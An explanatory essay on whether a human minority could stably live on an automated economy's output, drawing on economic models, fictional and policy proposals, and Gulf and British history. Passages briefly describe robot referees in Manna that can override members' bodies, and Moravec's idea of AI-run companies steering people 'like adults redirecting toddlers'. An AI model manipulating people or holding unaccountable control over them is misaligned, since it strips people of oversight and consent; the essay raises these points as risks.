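# Can a human minority stably share an automated economy's output?

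## What would it mean to share an automated economy's output among a minority?

An automated economy is one that no longer needs human labour to produce what people value, though some people may still work in it. Most households today live on wages, their own or a relative's, or on payments from a state that taxes wages. In an automated economy, most income would go to whoever owns the machines, and a minority could live on it. That minority might be the shareholders of the firms that run the machines, the citizens of one country, or all the biological humans in a world that also holds many artificial agents. The main doubt is whether such an arrangement would last, since owners, firms, states or AI systems that save more, grow faster or fight better might overtake the group.

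*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, makes the definition more exact. Every good and service must be technically possible to automate, or have a close substitute that is, and capital must be abundant. A machine need not replace a cellist in every respect, as long as listeners do not shift their spending to human cellists as machine-made music becomes plentiful.

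Capital here means everything productive besides labour, such as robots, computers, factories and land. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. It has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent in the developed world. The argument that it will rise towards 100 percent depends on a change in how machines and workers combine.

### Why ownership would decide who gets what

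As long as production needs both capital and labor, accumulating capital makes each unit of capital less valuable and each worker's labor more valuable. A carpenter with two hands, for example, gets little from a third hammer. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner gains by digging a new well, but if they all dig until water is plentiful, its price falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

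Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put this into a small model. They split all work into tasks. People can do any task, machines only the automated ones, and a surplus of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Call the stock of machines K, the number of workers L and the general level of productivity A. If machines can do half of the tasks, and if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (a measure of how readily one stands in for another) is 0.5, output works out at 4AKL/(K + L). If machines can do every task, output is simply A(K + L), because a unit of capital and a unit of labour are now interchangeable. With A and L both set at 1, the two formulas give these results:

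| Machines per worker | Wage, half the tasks automated | Capital share, half automated | Wage, all tasks automated | Capital share, all automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9% | 1.0 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1% | 1.0 | 99% |

If owners multiply their machines a hundredfold under half automation, their total income falls from 1 unit to about 0.04, while the wage nearly quadruples. Real capital shares have not fallen like this, because labour-saving inventions kept arriving alongside the new machines. Under full automation, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are, and all additional output goes to owners. The change can also come late and fast. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall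 by about 85 percent, starting at around 83 percent automation.

Workers would not necessarily starve. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Wages there stay above zero, settling at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the worker. Restrepo proves that workers as a whole earn at least as much as they would in an economy with no computing power. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, and the collapse is from a higher wage in between. Restrepo adds that this wage floor is no longer guaranteed if people and machines compete for some other scarce resource.

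Labour's share of income does vanish in Restrepo's model. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would perform about 10^28 at most. If pay is proportional to computing power, human work would then earn a tiny fraction of total income, even with wages higher than ever.

In an automated economy, the distribution of property would matter far more than it does now. Work spreads income widely because everyone has exactly one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their heirs (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026). About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the public stock that households held,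 and the poorer half owned 1 percent, according to Trammell and Patel.

Owners might stop needing workers' savings as well as their work. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) treat AI as "artificial labour", a form of capital that does a person's work and that its owners can reproduce and expand. During the transition, workers' savings from their wages still pay for some of the new machines. They define a "breakaway" point at which the income from capital and artificial labour generates enough saving to pay for further automation by itself. Past that point, automation requires nothing from people without property. Any income they have beyond a wage has to come from some entitlement, such as a citizen's dividend or a grant of shares.

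### How near such an economy is

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the capital share may rise but disputes the inference that it will reach 100 percent. The title refers to Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit as the rich accumulate capital. Owners keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus what savers demand for delaying consumption. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year because better models appear, and savers want 3 percent, accumulation can continue indefinitely only if the return stays above 33 percent however large the capital stock grows. Otherwise it stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

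The hurdle is probably lower than it sounds. Machines go out of date because new ones are better or cheaper, which also means that the same amount of saving buys more machine work each year. Albrecht is still right that the limit needs a separate argument, but ownership matters even so, because a capital share of 80 percent would already give most income to owners.

Automation may also stall at particular tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model to reflect the old observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than mathematics. If essential physical tasks need too much computing power, people keep doing them and labour keeps a positive share of income.

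By late 2026 the world was well short of near-complete automation. American workers received 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, while employers had about 7.5 million unfilled jobs, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In mid-2026 the best AI agent could complete 16.1 percent of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5 percent eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The set excludes physical work.

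The low labour share is weak evidence about AI. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and most of the decline since then came before AI could do much paid work. Whether a minority could stably share the output is therefore a question about what would happen if automation became nearly complete.

### A minority of humans, or humans as a minority

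"Minority" covers two cases. In the first, only some humans have a claim on the output. They might be a class of shareholders, or an enclave that holds its own territory and machines and shares their output within its borders. In the second, every biological human belongs to the group, and humans are a minority because artificial agents outnumber them.

Humans could become a minority quickly. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), considers uploads, which are human minds scanned and run on computers. An upload could copy itself almost instantly and the copy would need no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days or less. The same goes for other AI systems.

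For counting income, it makes almost no difference whether outside owners are foreigners or autonomous AI systems. Growiec and colleagues model a country in which outsiders own part of the machines and AI services, and they point out that inequality among the country's own people is identical in both cases, since the income goes to outsiders either way. This equivalence is narrow, though, because it leaves out what the recipients do with the money.

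In both cases, the members' share could shrink as the economy grows. They may save less than their rivals, new wealth may go to the people or machines that create it, rising land and energy prices may price them out, and less generous competitors may outgrow them. All of these pressures are stronger when the competitors are artificial, because machines can be copied quickly.

History has many examples of rentiers, meaning people or states that live on income from property rather than work, but all of them lived among other humans. Their experience applies directly to a minority of humans, but only by analogy to humanity as a whole. Both groups could face stronger outsiders, which would be foreign armies for a minority and AI systems for humanity. Both could also lose control of the machines, because a shareholder class would rely on AI systems to run its property just as humanity would. But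 a shareholder class that lost control might find allies among the humans outside it, while humanity as a whole would have no other humans to turn to.

### Level, share and control

The members' level, share and control could each go wrong without the others doing so. Level is what members can consume, share is the fraction of all wealth they own, and control is their ability to direct the machines and institutions that pay them.

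Suppose the world's wealth is 100 units and the group owns 90 of them. Its members consume 2 percent of their wealth each year, which is 1.8 units at first. A century later the group owns 9,000 units and consumes 180 a year, while everyone else's wealth has grown from 10 units to 891,000. If the group is still the same size, each member consumes a hundred times as much as before, yet the group's share of the world's wealth has fallen from 90 percent to 1 percent. The share fell because the group's wealth grew at about 4.7 percent a year and everyone else's at about 12.1 percent, not because anyone took anything from the group.

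The example does not specify how much control the members have. The members might still appoint the managers of their 9,000 units and dismiss them at will. Or the money might arrive each month from a trust that no member can instruct, run by AI systems that no member understands. The members could also lose control first, while still holding legal title to 90 percent of everything.

Bostrom similarly distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. He considers "eudaemonic" agents, which spend resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as love, games, art and conversation, at some cost to their competitiveness. Their rivals do only what makes them more competitive. In the first sense, the rivals gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps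 in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and of wealth keep shrinking. The members in the numerical example are outcompeted only in this second, milder sense.

Bostrom calls even the milder outcome a disaster, because the rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. Later in the same paper he allows that such rivals could be beneficial on balance if they enlarged the total by enough, even if the eudaemonic fraction shrank. The two passages are compatible, but they make the verdict depend on how the resources would otherwise have been used. Someone who asks only whether the members will live well can set aside this judgement about the value of the whole future. It is harder to set aside his doubt that eudaemonic agents could in the long run stop much stronger competitors from expropriating them, because expropriation would turn the milder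 outcome into the worse one.

Bostrom's distinction is also not between humans and machines. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so an upload that loves music counts as eudaemonic. Applying the distinction to biological humans as a group uses the structure of his argument but not his reason for caring about the distinction.

"Stable" means something different for each quantity. The level is stable if consumption per member stays above some decent floor indefinitely, including through wars and crashes. A group that keeps growing faster than its income will eventually fail this test, even if nobody takes anything from it. The share is stable if it stays above some fixed positive fraction. It can fall from 90 percent to 1 percent and still be stable if it then settles at 1 percent, but not if it keeps shrinking towards zero. Control is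 stable if the members can always redirect or replace whatever pays them, and no rival can take that power away. Without control, their consumption stays high only as long as whoever has control chooses to keep paying them.

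## How would the output be shared, and among whom?

Any plan for sharing an automated economy's output has to specify who belongs, what the members hold, how they get goods and who directs the machines. The most complete set of answers is in Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003), which describes two countries after robots have taken over nearly all work. In the United States a few rich people own everything, and the unemployed live in welfare dormitories. In Australia a company called 4GC owns the land and the machines, and its shareholders live on what the robots make.

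### The Australia Project

The founder of 4GC sells one billion shares at $1,000 each, which raises $1 trillion. A person can hold several shares but use only one. The narrator, Jacob, has two because his father bought them for him years before, and he gives the spare to his roommate. The company buys 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback for $250 billion. It also buys mines, factories and firms around the world, and builds automated factories that make more robots. Making a billion people self-sufficient costs about $600 billion in all. Later the citizens of Australia decide to merge with the project, which then covers the whole continent.

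Every member gets 1,000 credits a week and has no way to earn more. The credits ration whatever is in limited supply, such as the electricity available on a given day, and a product's price reflects only the resources that go into it. An outfit costs 6 credits and housing costs 100 to 500 a week, so many members never spend their full allowance. Members can also pool their credits. In one of Brain's examples, millions of people commit credits in advance for a trip to a hotel in orbit, and the robots build space elevators to meet the demand.

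No firm has to make a profit, so the robots will make three copies of a dress as readily as a million. If someone proposes a new kind of restaurant, they ask 1,000 people whether it appeals to them, open one, and copy it elsewhere if it does well. The project also devotes a large block of resources to scientists and inventors. Somebody must therefore decide how to divide resources between research and consumption, and Brain does not explain how the members would settle that.

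No member owns anything outright. People keep what they order until they die or hand it back, and then the robots recycle it. Members therefore have nothing to bequeath, which keeps some families from growing richer than others over the generations.

In Brain's account, the robots run everything day to day, under rules the members make together. Most members have a computer implanted in the neck, which connects the brain to the network and carries every sensation and movement. Robot "referees" monitor this feed. If a man runs at someone with a raised bat, a referee can disconnect his brain from his muscles and take over his body. Jacob asks his guide, Linda, what would stop someone from seizing the system and turning everyone into zombies. She replies that the machines learn as people do and weigh each new instruction instead of blindly executing it, and that their moral code is stricter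 than most people's.

That is an assurance about the machines' character, but it gives the members no way to overrule the machines if that character turns out to be bad. Widerquist (2014) similarly complained in a review of *Manna* that the characters give a central computer system great power over their lives and bodies, and that the book ignores the danger of misuse, which some readers will fear.

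### Could $600 a head pay for it?

Brain's figures for land are reasonable. The original purchase comes to 960 million acres at about $260 an acre, or just under one acre per member. After the merger, each member has nearly two acres. Much of Australia is desert, but about half the members live almost entirely in virtual worlds and need little more than food, water and a small room.

The spending is much harder to believe. It comes to $600 per member, and if that includes the land, only $350 is left for mines, factories, robots and housing. Household wealth worldwide is now more than $400 trillion, or over $50,000 per person. Even after adjusting for inflation since 2003, Brain's members start with one or two percent of that, yet he promises them a far better life than the average person has today.

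The scheme could still work if the robots build more robots quickly enough. Going from $350 of equipment per member to $50,000 takes about seven doublings. If the stock of machines doubled every year, that would take about seven years, which is also how long it would take to bring in a billion people at Brain's rate of 400,000 arrivals a day. If the stock doubled every ten years, it would take about seventy years. So the $600 is best read as a down payment, and the budget depends on how fast machines can copy themselves from local materials.

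### Neighbours and newborns

Brain mentions no army in his account of Australia. The American rich control their country's military and its robotic security forces. They let shareholders emigrate because that leaves fewer people to feed, but this doesn't explain why they would leave Australia alone if they came to want its abundant minerals.

Brain also assumes that the sharing society advances faster than the unequal one. In his story, America's rich sue one another too much to cooperate on large projects, so America is still decades away from having space elevators when Australia's are already running. If Brain is right, the sharing society doesn't need to worry about being overtaken. But he doesn't explain why rich owners with equally good robots would stay so bad at using them.

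Brain says even less about births. Members have children and live 30 years longer than Americans, but he gives no rule for whether a newborn receives a share. If membership grew by 1 percent a year, the land per member would halve in about 70 years. Recycling keeps materials from running out but doesn't create more of them, so a growing membership would eventually have to accept smaller allowances, limit births or expand.

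### Moravec's pension from birth

Brain's members buy their way into a new society, but the roboticist Hans Moravec thought an existing pension system could produce much the same result. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) starts from a problem with the circulation of money. Households buy food and manufactured goods from industry, and the money returns to them because industry pays wages and its workers buy services from everyone else. Robots don't buy services such as restaurant meals or concerts, so if they replace industry's last workers, the money stops returning to households. In the extreme case, the robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

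Dividends would still distribute some of the output, but only to shareholders. Moravec compares the result to feudal society, with robots as the serfs and shares as the land. He doubts that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would tolerate it.

Moravec's remedy is to extend Social Security, the American public pension, which pays retirees mostly out of current workers' wages. He expected that when the large generation born after the Second World War retired, there would be too few workers to support it, so the government would have to add money from general taxes. Taxes on robot companies could then supply a growing share. As he told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the government would lower the retirement age in steps as automation shut people out of work, until everyone was retired from birth.

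Pensioners would buy what they want in ordinary markets. If the pension is their only income, they can spend each year only what the companies have paid in tax, and the companies can collect from them only what they spend. The tax rate therefore determines how output is divided. At a higher rate, people buy more of what the robots make and companies keep less for their own expansion. Moravec assumes that companies will depend on human customers for most of their income. If companies could prosper by trading with one another, the threat of losing those customers would have little effect on them.

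The companies in his scheme have no human staff, but they can own property and make contracts, as corporations do now. Only humans vote. Moravec expects voters to spend most of their political effort protecting their pensions, and he gives them several instruments besides taxation:

- They can fine or dissolve a company that breaks the law, or pay other companies to use force against it.
- They can require every company's software to include a body of law that it cannot want to break. Moravec's model is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the rules in Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people.
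- They can require law-abiding companies to act together against any outlaw, and can split companies that grow too large.

This gives pensioners more power than most people who live on cash benefits, provided that the voters stay in charge. But Moravec also says that companies competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The same skill would work on voters and could undermine their control, though he doesn't discuss this.

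Membership depends on biology. People may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further, for example by moving into a robot body, must give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they get a payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space. The rule makes clear who belongs, but it creates a population of rivals in space whose growth nobody limits.

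### Albus's citizen investors

Moravec describes an alternative by James Albus, an engineer who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, in which the government would give all citizens stock in trusts that own automated industries. Albus's own later version, in *Path to a Better World* (2011), relies more on loans than gifts. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would issue credit to local banks, which would lend it to ordinary citizens to invest in approved funds. The funds would finance new plant and machinery, and their profits would first repay the loans and then pay the citizens dividends.

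Suppose a citizen borrows $10,000 at 3 percent interest to invest in the fund, which earns 7 percent, or $700 a year. If all of that goes towards the loan, the citizen pays it off in about 19 years and receives $700 a year from then on. A citizen who takes out another loan of the same size every year would have paid off about twenty after four decades and would receive more than $14,000 a year. This fits Albus's estimate that his plan would take three or four decades to make people financially independent.

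If the fund in this example earned only 2 percent, its $200 would not cover the $300 of interest, and the citizen would build up a debt unless the state absorbed the loss. The scheme therefore works well only if automated industry is very profitable, and people might need the income just as much if competition drives profits down.

New credit of $10,000 a year for each of 250 million adults would total $2.5 trillion a year, which would also push up prices. Albus therefore adds a compulsory savings programme, which would deduct money from people's pay and give them five-year bonds in return. High earners would save more than low earners, and officials would adjust the deductions every month according to indicators of inflation. This could work during a transition, but a fully automated economy would have few wages to deduct from, so the government would need some other way to restrain spending.

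Albus wants no upper limit on wealth. His citizens own assets individually, buy goods in ordinary markets and may take jobs for extra money or satisfaction. Managers run the machines on behalf of shareholders, and whoever approves the funds decides which firms the citizens can finance. The economist James Meade imagined a similar society decades earlier. In *Property-Owning Democracy*, he supposes that a magic wand has spread property equally across all the citizens of an automated economy. Albus would try to spread it through bank credit. Meade adds that financial institutions would have to pool many moderate holdings.

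### How much control do the members get?

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, argue that schemes of this kind differ mainly in how much control they give people over the capital. (They take "AGI", artificial general intelligence, to include full robotics.) They rank five arrangements from least control to most, setting aside how the state raises the money and how much.

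| Arrangement | What a member holds | How a member can influence the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing enforceable | No way at all |
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment from the state | By voting for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A claim on dividends from assets the state owns | Through the state, which also votes as a shareholder |
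| Universal basic capital | Shares or other income-producing assets | By voting as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines or buildings | By redirecting, stopping or destroying them |

Philanthropy could in principle last. Suppose the owners of the robots benefit from cooperating with one another, and each will cooperate only with owners who give something to the public every year. Then each owner has a selfish reason to give. But a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the custom, and the people who live on the donations would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

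The kill switch is at the other extreme. Each citizen would own a valuable piece of equipment and a device that can shut it down, so people could withhold capital as strikers now withhold labour. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They include it to show that people could have far more direct control than a share certificate provides.

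A sovereign wealth fund and basic capital have a practical advantage over basic income, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the firm goes, whereas a government can tax and regulate only the business that firms do within its reach. Moravec describes a future in which small self-governing "tribes" rely on taxing robot companies, and a tribe that taxes too heavily drives them away and loses the revenue.

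The ranking is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge. Suppose 300 million citizens each own an equal share of every large company. Each can vote as a shareholder, but a single vote changes nothing, and organising the others is expensive. A state fund that votes all the shares as one block could dismiss a company's board. Such a fund may give citizens more power over the companies than shares of their own would if they really control their government, but otherwise it gives that power to whoever runs the state.

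Arrangements that give citizens more control can also leave them with a smaller share. If the law entitles citizens to 20 percent of national income as cash, they receive 20 percent however fast the economy grows, as long as the government enforces the law. If they instead own 20 percent of the capital and spend all their dividends while other owners reinvest, their fraction of the capital will shrink.

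Universal basic services, such as free housing, food and health care, are on Trammell and Ho's list of proposals but have no separate place in the ranking. They give people about as much say over the capital as basic income does, and less say over what they consume. The American half of *Manna* is a grim example. The government there has stopped sending welfare checks because giving recipients choices was expensive. Instead, it houses them in 5-by-10-foot rooms that they can't leave for good, feeds them in 15-minute shifts, and adds bunk beds when it wants to save money. In Brain's story, the residents also pass on a rumour, which they can't check, that the government puts contraceptives in the water.

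Publicly owned capital can fund either services or cash payments. Norway uses its sovereign wealth fund to help pay for public services, while Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents.

The Australia Project is closest to a sovereign wealth fund, with a company in place of the state. Each member has a share and a say in the rules, but nobody has a machine of their own to switch off. The only individual switch is a referee's power to switch off a member. Moravec's pension is a basic income with unusually strong regulation, and Albus's plan is basic capital.

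Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might provide capital directly, rather than leave people to buy control with their basic income by purchasing voting shares or a family farm. First, people used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Second, a large fund can reach investments that small savers cannot, and can vote its shares more cheaply. Third, one person's capital may protect others, because widespread ownership would make it harder for the richest to dominate everyone else in a world of self-replicating drones. People don't get the full benefit of the protection their capital gives their neighbours, so they would buy too little capital if left to choose. This third reason is the strongest, because better financial advice could fix the saving problem but not this one.

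### Proposals for existing countries

Cash is still the best-known option. Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed a basic income, according to Trammell and Ho. Several other proposals would give the public a stake in companies.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2024) wants governments to make the largest technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay every citizen an equal dividend. If a company with 100 shares issued 10 more to the trust, the trust would own about 9 percent of the company, and the existing owners would bear the cost because their stakes would shrink. He argues that taxpayers and users have earned this stake because public research and people's data helped build the machines. This is a sovereign wealth fund in Trammell and Ho's ranking.

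*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes that the United States pass a tax on corporate equity now, to take effect only if an index of job disruption showed a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. The plan builds on a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. If the public kept all the shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years.

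The argument for preparing a tax in advance is that mass unemployment would cut the government's income just when more people needed help, because 84 percent of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes. Waiting for the crisis is also risky, because by then the companies might be far richer and better able to get the law repealed, and at 2.5 percent a year the public's stake would still take decades to build.

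The United States has enacted something much smaller. A law passed in July 2025 provides $1,000, invested in American stocks, for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. This is basic capital in form, but if the money tripled by the time the child turned 18 and then yielded 4 percent, it would pay $120 a year.

### Who would be left out?

These plans cover the citizens of one country. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even under a generous American scheme, a small minority would live on the machines' output while most of humanity had no claim to it. The problem is worse for countries without a large AI company. They can't easily force a foreign firm to issue shares to their citizens, and buying the shares takes money.

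Moravec hoped that such countries could attract robot companies by offering sites and raw materials at low tax rates, since the companies would no longer need a trained workforce. He told Blair that a company settling in a country should pay taxes to the local people, and that this would require "a little bit of human collusion", perhaps through bodies like the UN or the World Bank. He was right to add that condition, because if companies can settle anywhere and need no local workers, countries have little to bargain with and may undercut one another until the tax brings in almost nothing.

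*Manna* is less restrictive about nationality but still leaves most people out, since the equality Brain describes applies only to people whose shares have been paid for. A billion members would have been about one in six of the people alive in 2003. One of Brain's characters recalls that billions of people then lived on a dollar or two a day, so a $1,000 share would have cost them 500 to 1,000 days' income.

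Full automation would also give members a new reason to keep others out. A migrant today usually brings labour, which can make the existing population better off. In an automated economy, a newcomer would bring little that the machines can't supply and would take an equal share of the output. In a group of a million, one more member would reduce everyone else's income by about a millionth, but doubling the membership would halve it unless the machines' output also grew. Brain avoids this conflict because his newcomers' shares are already paid for, so the members can afford to send recruiters for them.

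A few proposals would include every human. *Automation and political power*, a forum essay, advocates "universal basic ownership", in which everyone on Earth owns part of the world's capital by birthright and lives on the dividends. It argues against a simple basic income because whoever distributes the money could easily threaten people with no other support by cutting it off. Even with universal ownership, humans as a whole could still become a minority among artificial agents.

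## How have groups that live on property income fared?

Moravec's real-world example of people retired from birth was the citizens of Persian Gulf oil monarchies such as Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Foreign workers, paid with oil money, do the work there that robots would do in his future. Citizens had free health care and schooling and undemanding government jobs. Most seemed content simply to live their lives, and the only danger he saw came from poorer neighbours. He published this in 1993, so there are now three more decades of evidence. Other groups, including Britain's landowners, the Osage people of Oklahoma and the residents of Alaska, have also lived on property income.

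### The Gulf states

Kuwait, the UAE and Qatar, which Moravec left out, are closer parallels to a minority living on the output than Saudi Arabia, where citizens are a majority. Kuwait had 5.31 million residents in June 2026, according to Arab Times' *Expat boom lifts Kuwait population to 5.31 mln* (2026). Martín's *Decenas de miles de mujeres kuwaitíes, en un limbo apátrida* puts citizens at just over 30 percent of Kuwait's population. Qatar and the UAE don't publish how many of their residents are citizens, but De Bel-Air's *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (2025) puts foreigners at 88 percent of Qatar's residents and 87 percent of the UAE's in 2022.

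Kuwaitis receive much of their share of the country's oil income as government salaries. Of the 431,385 Kuwaitis with jobs in June 2026, 358,100 worked for the government. Kuwaitis earned 1,603 dinars a month on average, against 356 for foreigners, according to Sada El-Balad's report on Kuwait's labour market (2026). Education explains part of the gap, since more than half of Kuwaiti workers have degrees, against 14.6 percent of foreign workers, according to Siasat's *Indians remain Kuwait's largest expat workforce in 2025*. But private firms can hire foreigners for much less, and Kuwaitis hold only about 4 percent of private-sector jobs.

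Citizens also get subsidised housing, pensions, social insurance, and better access to schools and hospitals than foreigners do. Martín takes this list from a UN investigator's account of what people lose when they lose their nationality.

Gulf governments put part of their surplus oil income into sovereign wealth funds. In March 2026 the largest funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE held more than $3.6 trillion, about one and a half times the Gulf's annual output (Shahine Salha, 2026, *In the Iran war, the Gulf's shock absorber is still oil*). Outside estimates put Kuwait's holdings at roughly $1 trillion, or about $640,000 per citizen. A 4 percent return on that would give each citizen about $25,600 a year without any new oil income.

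Kuwait's citizen population also grew from 1.15 million in 2010 to 1.57 million in 2024, according to GLMM's *GCC* (2026), a table from a research programme on Gulf migration. Any income the citizens share equally had to grow by 36 percent over those fourteen years to keep the amount per person the same.

War tested the reserves in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian attacks on shipping closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only export route for Kuwait and Qatar. Sada El-Balad reported that Kuwait pumped 2.58 million barrels of oil a day in February but only 570,000 in April and May, when its storage tanks were full. Qatar's oil and gas revenue in the second quarter was 97 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Oman finances strengthen as high oil prices offset regional conflict impact* (2026).

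Both states have enough savings to cover such a shortfall for some time, so the funds protected what current members receive. But drawing on those savings leaves less for later members. Kuwait passed a law that lets the government borrow from its Future Generations Fund, and Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) warns that the war is straining reserves meant to pay for the move away from oil.

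About three quarters of what the Gulf funds invest goes abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *War will drain the Gulf's $6trn treasure chest*. A blockade can't cut off foreign holdings such as shares in American companies. But the funds have also invested heavily in property, private loans and AI start-ups, and they could sell some of these quickly only at a steep loss.

### Losing membership in Kuwait

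Kuwait's government has put the income of tens of thousands of its own people at risk. In 2024 the emir, Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved the elected National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution. *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality* (Stockwood, 2026) describes the mass review of nationality files that followed.

By mid-April 2026 an independent monitor had counted 71,059 revocations of Kuwaiti citizenship in the official gazette, equal to about 4.6 percent of all citizens. One academic estimates that the campaign has affected 250,000 to 300,000 people, nearly one Kuwaiti in five, including those who derived their nationality from someone who lost it. Both figures appear in ADHRB's *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). The campaign continued in October, when the government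 revoked the citizenship of another 415 people, including a billionaire, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

The government says the review corrects fraud, forgery and illegal dual nationality, and some of the files may well have been fraudulent. But the campaign has most affected women who became Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men, under a provision that the state has since repealed. In *Visit to Kuwait*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, Alsalem (2026) objects that the authorities applied the law retroactively and extended revocations to whole families. A single decree in 2026 also revoked the nationality of 2,176 adults who had lawfully acquired it through their Kuwaiti mothers.

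Critics of the government have lost their nationality too. Stockwood describes a decree that revoked a well-known preacher's nationality without citing any violation of the nationality law, and another in July 2026 against five peaceful activists in exile. According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, the 2026 rules allow the state to revoke the nationality of even Kuwaitis by origin. A law of April 2026 treats nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which leaves the courts little power to review them. ADHRB reports that the government abolished naturalisation in July.

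A group that shares a fixed income has an incentive to expel members as well as to keep newcomers out, since removing 4.6 percent of members raises each remaining member's share by about 4.8 percent. This may not have been the Kuwaiti government's motive, but neither a parliament nor the courts could stop the expulsions.

Qatar and the UAE have not carried out anything on this scale, but their citizens have little formal power to prevent it. Qatar held its only national legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections by referendum in 2024. In the UAE, the rulers appoint half of an advisory council and choose who may vote for the other half. (Political scientists developed the theory of rentier states, which holds that governments with little need for taxes have little need to answer to citizens, largely from countries like these.)

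### The invasion of 1990

Moravec's worry about neighbours was well founded. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, overran it within about two days and declared it an Iraqi province before the end of the month. Kuwait had around 20,000 soldiers against Iraq's close to a million. Iraq took control of the oil wells, the ministries and the citizens' homes.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the government fled to Saudi Arabia. It still had its foreign investments, which it used to support Kuwaitis in exile and help pay for the war. But its access to this money depended on the goodwill of outsiders. The United States froze Kuwaiti assets on the day of the invasion to keep them from Iraq, then released funds to the exiled government.

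A US-led coalition authorised by the UN Security Council drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, of which its allies reimbursed about $54 billion, including some $16 billion from Kuwait. Iraq paid $52.4 billion in compensation for the invasion, much of it to Kuwaiti claimants, and made the last payment in 2022.

The Kuwaitis recovered their income and property after Iraq's invasion, but they couldn't have done it alone. Other states helped because they needed Gulf oil, didn't want Iraq to control so much of it, and wanted to show that one country can't simply annex another. A rich group with a weak army can survive if stronger outsiders gain more from protecting it than from robbing it.

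### British landowners, 1800 to 1950

People who doubt that humans would keep their share of an automated economy often cite the British aristocracy, which owned most of the country's capital when industrialisation began but later lost its dominance. Economic historians' figures support part of this argument.

An official survey in the 1870s showed that fewer than 7,000 people owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, as F. M. L. Thompson reports in *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963). Landowners also remained the richest group for longer than is usually assumed. In *Men of Property* (1981), W. D. Rubinstein concluded from records of estates left at death that more than half of the richest people in Britain were landowners until about 1880, a century after factories began to spread.

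For most of that century, industry made landowners richer. A growing urban population needed food, which pushed up farm rents. Many landowners also profited from coal under their estates, and others from towns spreading onto their land. Some invested directly. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the second Marquess of Bute built the first of Cardiff's great docks, which opened in 1839. The Grosvenor family developed its fields on the edge of London into Mayfair and Belgravia, and is still one of the richest in the country.

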